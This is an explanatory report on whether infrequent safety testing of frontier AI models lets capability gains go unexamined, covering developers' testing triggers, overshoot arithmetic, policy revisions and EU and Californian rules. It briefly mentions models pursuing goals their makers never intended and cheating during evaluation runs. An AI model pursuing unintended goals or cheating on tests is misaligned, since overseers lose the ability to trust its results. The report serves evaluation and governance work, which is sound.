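# Does infrequent safety testing of frontier AI models let larger capability jumps go unexamined?

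## What a safety gate is and what counts as an unexamined jump

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, so developers test new models for dangerous capabilities. Much of this testing happens at a few set points, often shortly before release. A safety gate is a point where the developer must evaluate and approve a model before it moves to its next stage, such as use by the company's own staff or release to the public.

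Developers continue training models and using them internally between gates, so a developer that tests rarely may reach a gate with a model much stronger than the last one it examined. Whether rare testing lets larger gains go unexamined depends on what counts as a gain, who has already measured it and whether anyone was using the model in the meantime.

### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, which often overlap. The developer first collects and cleans the data. Next comes pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Pre-training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. During training,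 the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test while the training run continues.

Post-training is the training that follows that initial run. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers typically alternate between this training and tests until the model meets their specification. They then build the model into a working system, with filters and "scaffolding", extra software that lets the model plan and use tools. The next stage is deployment, which can be internal (the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without public release) or external (customers or the public use it). Developers continue to update the model after deployment, often through more fine-tuning.

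A model can become more capable at almost any of these stages. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier ones came mostly from larger initial training runs. A developer that tested only the base model would miss much of what its product can do.

Safety evaluations can also take place at almost any stage of development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the options in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Before training starts, a developer can identify the planned training runs most likely to produce a large advance and consider the threats they might pose. During pre-training, it can track how well the model predicts scientific or technical text. This measure works earlier than ordinary question-and-answer tests, which may reveal little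 about an early model that has had no fine-tuning.

A gate can also be placed within post-training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The next possible gate is before internal deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for testing at this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) because thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model could pursue goals its makers never intended. Tests just before release come too late for all of these risks. METR accepts that such tests are probably necessary as well, but asks developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

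*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer on the governance of internal deployment, described it as unclear whether internal systems went through the same assessment as released ones. Some companies have since described reviews before internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a section on its process for these reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

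A model can pass a gate without anyone having measured its abilities. The checks that EconoTimes lists for OpenAI's step from research to staff use concern whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. A model could pass both checks and still have gained a great deal of ability that nobody had measured. A gate limits unexamined growth only if it includes tests of capability. OpenAI does run such tests at other times. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* provides for capability evaluations both during development and before deployment.

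### What happens in an evaluation

The evaluation interval is the time, compute or development work between two successive safety evaluations. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. A developer can space its tests by the calendar or by the amount of training done. These schedules can differ widely, because a company that suddenly doubles its stock of chips can do much more training in the same amount of time.

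Evaluations also differ in depth. A screening test is a cheap, usually automated evaluation, such as a set of biology questions with known answers. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that such tests take days. Closer study of a model near a danger level, with expert review and manual testing, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. Developers can run screening tests often throughout training to identify which models need closer study.

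Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. They may try many ways of wording a request, supply tools, allow more computation per answer, or use a version trained not to refuse. Too little elicitation gives a falsely reassuring low score. If testers draw out the new model's abilities more skilfully than the old one's, part of the apparent gain comes from the testers. A gate result can also become outdated even when the weights stay the same, because outsiders keep learning how to get more from the model. The Forum warns that abilities nobody could reach at launch may become accessible months later through better prompts or tools.

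Most developers' safety frameworks tie these measurements to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance that triggers stronger safeguards or further risk assessment. One example from the Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Overshoot is how far a model is past the threshold by the time an evaluation shows it has crossed.

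Developers can change their thresholds, which can alter a model's overshoot even if the model stays the same. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A safety gate requires a decision about whether to proceed, while a test alone does not. The Frontier Model Forum describes designated people with the authority to make "go/no-go" decisions about deployment or about continuing a training run. A developer can run a screening test every week without anyone having to approve anything. Such tests reduce the amount of unmeasured capability growth, but they don't add gates.

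### Jump, unexamined growth and time in use

The question of infrequent testing runs together three quantities, which can move independently of one another.

A capability jump is the difference in measured ability between one evaluated version and the next. A version is a model that the developer puts forward for use or release. A checkpoint that staff test in passing and then train further does not count.

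Unexamined growth is the part of a capability jump that existed in some model before any safety evaluation measured it. Taken strictly, all growth exists for at least a moment before anyone can measure it, so the useful figure is how much stands unmeasured at one time. If A(t) is the highest ability in any of the developer's models on day t, and M(t) is the highest ability that its safety evaluations have measured by that day, the unexamined growth on that day is

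U(t) = A(t) − M(t).

Time in use before testing is the period from the day staff or company systems begin to rely on a model to its first safety evaluation. The starting date can be unclear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to a blurred boundary between "research", which rules may exempt, and "deployment", which they cover. If engineers let a half-trained model write code for the company's next project, time in use should arguably be counted from then.

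An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a lab's current model scored 40 points at its last gate. A new model reaches 40 points on 1 March and gains 10 points a month until training ends on 1 June, at 70. Staff start using it that day. The lab runs no safety tests on it until 1 July, when it evaluates the model for release. The capability jump is 30 points. All 30 went unexamined throughout June, and staff used the model for 30 days before anyone tested it.

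Now suppose the same lab tests a checkpoint on the first of each month from April to June, gets the results the same day, and gives staff access only after the June test. The jump between the two released models is still 30 points, but unexamined growth peaks at 10 points just before each test, and nobody uses an untested model.

A lab that looks more cautious could do worse on one measure. It might stop training at 50 points on 1 April, give this modest update to its staff, and not test it until 1 July.

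| Practice | Capability jump | Most unexamined growth at one time | Use before first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only at the release gate | 30 points | 30 points | 30 days |
| Tests a checkpoint every month | 30 points | 10 points | None |
| Makes a small update and tests late | 10 points | 10 points | 91 days |

If the danger threshold is 55 points, the model that gained 30 points crossed it in mid-April. With monthly tests, the lab learns of the crossing on 1 May, when the model scores 60 and has overshot the threshold by 5 points. With a release gate alone, the lab learns on 1 July, when the overshoot is 15 points and the model has been in use for a month.

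The monthly tests have this advantage only if they measure ability accurately. If weak elicitation had produced a score of 62 on 1 June for a model whose real ability was 70, 8 points would have gone unexamined until the release gate, while the lab believed its results were up to date. Changes made after a checkpoint test can also go unexamined. Some developers are exploring ways to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measures to confirm that the final model has stayed within bounds, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable.

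### A jump has no size without a scale

The "points" in the example could refer to any of several measures. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give roughly equal ability. Developers can calculate it before training ends, which makes it convenient for planning tests, but it measures what went into a model and only indirectly what the model can do. A benchmark index combines scores from many standard tests into one number. It measures performance directly, but it stops showing progress when the best models approach full marks. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

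The choice of unit can decide whether jumps seem to be growing. Suppose the time horizon of a lab's models rises from one hour to four hours between two gates, then to sixteen hours by the next gate. Both jumps are two doublings, but the second is four times as large when measured in hours.

No general measure of capability tracks every danger, either. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because a model can excel at one kind of task and fail at another that looks easier. The Frontier Model Forum says a model that can newly help with laboratory work may need thorough assessment even if it scores below the frontier on general tests. Its jump on a benchmark index could be zero or negative. For a gate meant to catch a particular danger, the most important scale is the one the developer used to set the threshold.

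### An arithmetical claim and a causal claim

People who worry about infrequent testing may mean only that the same growth, measured less often, appears in larger increments. If ability rises by g points a month and tests are n months apart, each test finds a gain of g × n points. At 10 points a month, each monthly test finds a gain of 10 points and each quarterly test a gain of 30. The total over a year is 120 either way, so the schedule affects only how much the developer learns at once.

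The capability a model gains between tests is its average rate of progress multiplied by the time between them, which needs no experiment to establish. Evidence is needed to show how large that gain is and whether more frequent tests would split it into smaller steps. Measured rates of progress show how much capability models gain over a typical interval. If an ability appears within a few days, monthly and quarterly tests will both find it fully developed, although the monthly test will usually find it sooner. Tests of successive checkpoints can show whether a gain built up gradually and whether a cheap test would have detected it earlier.

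The causal claim is that gates change how developers train and release models, and therefore the size of the capability steps between them. The effect could plausibly go in either direction. A thorough gate takes weeks of work and specialist staff whether the new model is slightly or vastly better than the last one, which gives a developer a reason to bundle several improvements into one submission. On the other hand, the Frontier Model Forum describes lighter assessment for models that are only incremental improvements, and some developers set in advance the size of gain that triggers fuller testing. Both practices reward smaller steps. A gate that applies only at release could also lead a company to keep a strong model in internal use for longer.

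The remedy depends on which of the two claims are true. If only the arithmetical claim is true, a developer can reduce unexamined growth by adding screening tests between its existing gates, without adding approvals. If the causal claim is also true, adding a gate might make the next step larger or smaller, depending on how burdensome the gate is to pass.

Release histories bear on the causal claim, but they can mislead. If a gate holds back one model until a stronger successor is ready, the public sees one step instead of two, even though research inside the company may have continued at the same pace. It would be better to compare the growth of a developer's best internal models before and after it added a gate, or to compare developers with similar resources and different gates, while allowing for changes in chips, methods and competition. Internal records of why a company combined, split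 or delayed its releases would be even more direct evidence. Little of this information is public. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how developers build and evaluate their most advanced models, and least of all about those in internal use.

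## How developers and laws set the interval between evaluations

Most developers have published rules for when they will test their unreleased models, though they publish little else about those models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve developers' safety policies, nine of which address the timing or frequency of evaluations. The rules use three kinds of trigger for testing: growth in effective compute by a set multiple, the passage of a set period, or a particular event, such as a public release. Each trigger can leave capability growth unexamined, so many policies combine them.

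### What each trigger can miss

Under a compute trigger, the next full test is due when a model's effective compute reaches a set multiple of the last fully tested model's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from K times as much training compute. While effective compute grows 64-fold, a developer tests six times with a 2x trigger, three times with a 4x trigger and twice with a 6x trigger.

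Whether a new model requires testing also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. If a company fully tests one model and then trains three more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before, the second of the three has nine times the effective compute of the tested model and exceeds a 4x threshold for new testing. If the company compared each model only with the one just before it, none of the three would exceed that threshold.

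Effective compute, defined this way, measures only the pretrained model, so it does not change when post-training makes the product more capable. Anthropic therefore also required evaluations after a set number of months, explaining that it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding. It also described measuring effective compute as an open research question.

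Calendar triggers catch gains from any source, but the interval between tests stays the same when progress speeds up. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a hypothetical in which effective compute normally grows ninefold per year, so two years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth. At that pace, a developer that tests every six months would face a ninefold increase between tests instead of a threefold one. A compute trigger would call for tests twice as often.

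Tying evaluations to events such as a model's release can guarantee that no new model reaches the public untested, and a company that releases more models then tests more. But a rule based only on release misses models that staff use for months beforehand, or that the company never releases. In its draft framework of February 2025, which METR quoted in an earlier edition of its compilation, xAI said it intended to run benchmarks before public deployment. Amazon promised evaluations during training, before deployment and before any major update that could meaningfully raise a model's capabilities.

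### Early warnings and the size of the margin

A wide interval doesn't have to produce overshoot if the tests give warning early enough. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. To cover the gap between rounds, it planned "early warning evaluations", tests set below the danger threshold, which the company calls a "critical capability level". A footnote specified that a model should pass these tests before it came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of that threshold.

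The margin works because it matches the interval between tests, with both set at 6x effective compute. Let T be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A well-calibrated warning goes off by T/6. If a model with effective compute C sets off no warning, C must be less than T/6, so the next test, at 6C, comes before the model reaches T. With a margin of only 3x, a model at 0.3T could set off no warning, and the next test would come at 1.8T, well past the threshold.

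This approach depends on whether testers can design evaluations that reliably give warning at the right distance from a dangerous capability. Anthropic's first policy also called for a 6x buffer. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not support confident predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The revised policy it published that month replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results.

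In the same revision, Anthropic doubled the calendar interval between evaluations. With a longer interval and no fixed margin, the policy relied on forecasts to show that a model would not cross a threshold between tests.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the policy's changelog, it also said the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

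A three-day overrun is a weak reason to double the interval. The broader reason deserves more weight, because frequent tests that underestimate a model may reveal less than better tests run less often. Anthropic's review of its own first year lends this some support, since it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. But Anthropic also judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, which makes it harder to argue that the shorter interval had done much damage. It gave no figures for how much ability the hurried tests had missed.

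From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment after either a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Under version 2.2, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order it.

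A model that did meet a trigger got a much deeper examination. Staff had to map the most likely ways it could contribute to a catastrophe, test versions without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities, and forecast how results might change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided, ideally within about a month of the trigger, whether the evidence showed the model was safely below the danger thresholds. If it did not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed one and apply stronger safeguards.

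This set a schedule for testing and a decision, but it did not strictly cap growth, because the model could keep improving during the month of testing and the word "ideally" allowed a longer delay. For a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than another 4x until stronger safeguards were ready.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report sets out the evidence about the models it covers, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. The reports are scheduled separately from new model releases.

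Both versions of Anthropic's policy use a six-month interval, but version 2.2 used it to set when staff had to test models, while version 3.4 uses it to set when the company has to publish a report. The report must contain capability and alignment evaluations for each model in its scope, but the policy sets no maximum time between tests. Anthropic could test every week and publish twice a year, or test once before each report. The change is therefore no evidence that the company now tests less often, but outsiders no longer have a stated testing interval to check it against.

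A Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date", which may fall up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers its models as of 1 June, and releases a modest update on 2 June. The next report might not appear until 1 January, seven months after the release. Anthropic also issues system cards with new releases, describing each model and its tests. If it judged the new model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it had already analysed in public, it would have to provide a separate analysis when it deployed the model.

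The rules for internal models are narrower. A Risk Report must cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that its risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Risks from chemical and biological weapons can trigger a separate analysis for a public model but not for an internal one.

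The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its finding, and the clause sets no deadline for reaching it. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches the finding on 1 May, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after use began. Each Risk Report must also review decisions to deploy such models internally since the previous report and discuss whether they still seem reasonable, which adds some accountability.

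Even so, the new policy gives outsiders information about internal models that a release-based rule would not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed this coverage. They also approved of Anthropic using the reports to explain why it decided to proceed, and wrote that no other frontier company did so in a structured way. But they pointed out that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

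### From multiples to events at other developers

OpenAI once required re-evaluation after a smaller increase in compute than any other large developer. In its December 2023 framework, as quoted by METR, the company promised to evaluate models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The timing rules in its April 2025 framework, also reproduced by METR, do not specify a compute multiple. They cover every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. They also cover significant changes in how a model is deployed and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains.

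OpenAI dropped a fixed number in this revision but explicitly named internal systems. It also commits to choosing a suitable checkpoint to assess before release if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the timing passage that METR quotes from the second version of its framework, released in February 2025, the company wrote of evaluating the most powerful models "regularly". It kept the early warnings and reserved the option of testing more often if rapid progress made its safety margin inadequate. In version 3.0, from September 2025, it committed to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and to another for later versions of that model if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary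 on the April 2026 revision, describes new, lower "tracked capability levels" that prompt a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full assessment at 4x effective compute or six months of post-training gains (2024) | Risk Report every three to six months, with no stated testing interval (2026) |
| OpenAI | Evaluation whenever effective compute more than doubles (2023) | Evaluation tied to external releases, major agentic systems and significant changes (2025) |
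| Google DeepMind | Evaluation every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Assessment at first external deployment and after material gains (2025) |
| Naver | Evaluation every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance (2024) | Assessments before and after launch (2026) |

Microsoft's February 2025 framework ties testing to both development stages and a fixed interval. According to METR, the company promised a "leading indicator assessment", a screening test for frontier-level ability, during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It would repeat the assessment at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A model that showed frontier capabilities would undergo deeper study. The six-month rule covers gains made after launch, which would be missed if only a release triggered testing.

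Rules that require a new assessment after a "material" or "significant" gain are somewhat circular, because a company may need to run the assessment to notice the gain that triggers it. Companies usually address this with a screening test that runs on its own schedule. Google DeepMind identifies such gains with capability evaluations, including automated benchmarks, which it may run, for example, at the end of a pre-training or post-training run. That would catch a large gain between two runs, but growth during a long run could still go unseen until the end. The coding-AI company Magic chose a more definite trigger. It committed to a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run.

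### What revisions remove and announcements omit

The compute multiples disappeared from separate documents at different times in 2025 and 2026, which makes the trend easy to overlook. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how fully developers disclose such changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers, recording whether the later version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added each one. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's changelog, marked-up text or announcement.

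Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Eight of the 230 were moves. Changes that made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another were counted as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the share to 70%. The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments that the revisions added, so a framework could lose several existing commitments and still become more demanding overall.

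Revisions often removed a number from commitments about triggers and thresholds, including Anthropic's 4x compute trigger. Zhu found that Anthropic gave the new reporting schedule when it announced version 3.0 but didn't say it had removed the trigger, so the study classed the change as partially announced. Williams and Freund's detailed list of changes in version 3.0 doesn't mention the trigger either. Anthropic had published marked-up texts for most of its smaller revisions but not for this one, the largest.

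Zhu treats the Risk Report schedule as a weaker replacement for the testing trigger. This is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's current public commitments, but it compares a rule about testing with a rule about reporting, and it can't show how the company's practice changed.

The study relied heavily on AI coders. A system built on Claude, Anthropic's own model family, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models also repeated the coding to check its reliability. Zhu reviewed many of the entries individually, but no other person coded them independently. On a sample of fifty entries, two further Claude models agreed closely with the final codes on the direction of change, with a score of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on whether a company had announced a change was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum for even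 tentative conclusions.

The 75% figure is thus more reliable than the study's findings about disclosure. Zhu reports that companies failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. On the stricter count, companies left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings unclear. That difference almost disappears when vague mentions count. Anyone can confirm that the 4x trigger is gone by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.4, without relying on a coder's judgment.

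Vague wording was already common before the 2026 revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score was 21% on risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring.

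These scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so a developer with a vague framework may test constantly while one with a precise framework misses its deadlines. But Stelling and colleagues found that wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it had kept its commitments. An outsider could have checked a company's records against a rule to test at every 4x, but can't check them against a commitment to test "regularly".

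### What European and Californian rules require

Developers can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its timing rules, which METR reproduces, combine all three kinds of trigger. Signatories must assess serious, large-scale risks throughout a model's life, including by running lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable points. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access, and they choose the time interval or multiple of training compute themselves.

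A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which requires another full assessment. The reporting deadline in Anthropic's version 3.4 does not require one.

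These fixed points all concern models on the market or about to enter it. Signatories must still run lighter evaluations on internal models, and may proceed with development or use only if they find the risks acceptable. But the quoted rules set no date for a full assessment of a model that stays inside the company.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers set more of the schedule. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its published framework must also explain how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". This clause covers internal use as well as deployment, but it requires the developer to describe its approach and doesn't prescribe a particular test.

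A separate clause requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Like the schedule for Anthropic's Risk Reports, this one covers when the developer reports assessments, while how often it carries them out depends largely on its own framework.

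According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as one. A precise testing interval therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague promise. The company can also change its framework, but Zhu notes that the law requires it to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of a material modification. These provisions do not prevent a developer from lengthening or removing its testing interval if it follows that procedure.

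## How much capability builds up between two evaluations

During a six-month gap between evaluations, AI models can improve slightly or a great deal, depending on the pace of progress. A short formula relates the length of the gap to the size of the gain, and published measurements of AI progress provide rough values for its inputs. Comparing release dates with test scores is then a way to check whether longer gaps between models go with larger gains in capability.

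### Jump and overshoot under steady growth

Suppose a developer's best model improves at a steady rate g per month on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The developer tests a copy of the model every T months and gets each result L months later, while development continues. The jump from one tested version to the next is

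jump = g × T.

The delay L does not affect the jump, because it pushes back both results equally. It does affect overshoot. If the model is as likely to cross a danger threshold at one moment as at any other, the wait until the next test averages T/2, and the result takes another L months to arrive. The model keeps improving throughout, so

average overshoot = g × (T/2 + L)

worst overshoot = g × (T + L).

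The worst case is a model that crosses the threshold just after a test. If ability counts as measured only once the test result is available, the same two expressions give the average and peak unexamined growth.

Cutting the delay by one month lowers the average overshoot as much as cutting the interval by two months. If a developer tests twice a year and needs a month to reach a result, the interval accounts for three-quarters of the average overshoot. If it tests monthly and still needs a month to reach a result, the delay accounts for two-thirds. Testing more often therefore helps less and less unless the analysis also gets faster.

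*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, describes what delays METR's work. The roughly 1,000 test runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated. A company that also has to weigh the results and reach a decision will need longer, and Anthropic's earlier policy aimed for about a month.

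Uneven spacing lengthens the average wait between a capability crossing a threshold and the next test, because a crossing at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If a developer alternates between gaps of two months and ten months, the wait is 4.3 months on average, compared with three months if the tests were evenly spaced six months apart.

### Turning a compute multiple into months

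The ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's hypothetical comes from two sources. Anthropic imagines a developer that triples its training compute in a year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. If effective compute grows G-fold per year, the time it takes to grow K-fold is

12 × ln K ÷ ln G months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At ninefold growth, a 4x trigger comes due after about 7.6 months, a 2x trigger after about 3.8 and a 6x trigger after about 9.8. At that pace, OpenAI's former 2x rule would have required about three evaluations a year, and Google DeepMind's former 6x rule, taken alone, little more than one.

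When progress doubles to 81-fold a year, each of those periods halves. The table applies the formulas to both growth rates, assuming each result takes one month. An overshoot of 2 means the model has twice the effective compute it had when it crossed the threshold. The averages are on the logarithmic scale.

| Interval | Yearly growth | Jump | Average overshoot | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
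| 1 month | 9x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 3 months | 9x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 2.1x |
| 6 months | 9x | 3x | 2.1x | 3.6x |
| 1 month | 81x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 3 months | 81x | 3x | 2.5x | 4.3x |
| 6 months | 81x | 9x | 4.3x | 13x |

If the rate of progress doubles and a developer responds by testing every three months instead of six, the jump between tests stays at 3x. The average overshoot still rises from 2.1x to 2.5x, because capability grows more during the month spent waiting for results. To hold the average at 2.1x, the developer would have to test every two months, or test every three months and also shorten the delay.

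A rule that triggers an evaluation whenever compute grows 4x keeps the jump at 4x however fast progress becomes, but any delay before the evaluation adds to it. With a one-month delay, the largest jump is 4.8x at the slower growth rate and 5.8x at the faster one.

A fourfold increase in effective compute does not make a model four times as good at hacking, so performance measures reflect what a safety check is meant to detect more directly than compute does.

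### How fast measured ability has grown

Growth in METR's time horizon is naturally measured in doublings, a logarithmic unit. In its January 2026 revision, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, the same as in its original study. For models released since 2023, the doubling time on the revised set of tasks was shorter, at 131 days.

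The time horizon grows 1.9-fold in six months if it doubles every 196 days, and 2.6-fold if it doubles every 131 days. Suppose a developer sets a danger threshold at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, tests every six months and gets results two weeks later. At the slower rate, by the time the developer learns that the model has crossed the threshold, its horizon will be about 12 hours on average and 16 hours in the worst case. The faster rate raises those figures to 14 hours and almost 23.

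Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of any single model's horizon. METR's method treats the time a human needs for each task as precisely known, although that time often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models alike cancels out when comparing two of them. A developer can therefore predict the growth between two tests better than it can tell how far a model is from an eight-hour threshold.

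However, equal multiples do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The simple formula is therefore more reliable for recent models, whose horizons run to hours, than for earlier models whose horizons fell within that range.

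Horizons also depend on the kind of work. The writer Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Shorter horizons alone would not change the overshoot, because the formula contains only the rate of growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If dangerous work is as messy as ordinary research, estimates based on METR's doubling time may overstate how much capability builds up between tests.

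### Has the rate itself increased?

Treating g as constant is a simplification. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the later ones, mainly over the next six months.

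On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers had not focused on in training, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

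A rising number of releases could make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI also ran the analysis on daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and the conclusions held. They may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. That limits how far ahead anyone can safely set a testing interval.

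Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. Scores used to rise about 3 points in six months and now rise 7, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A developer that once tested every twelve months would now have to test about every five months to keep the jumps between tests the same size.

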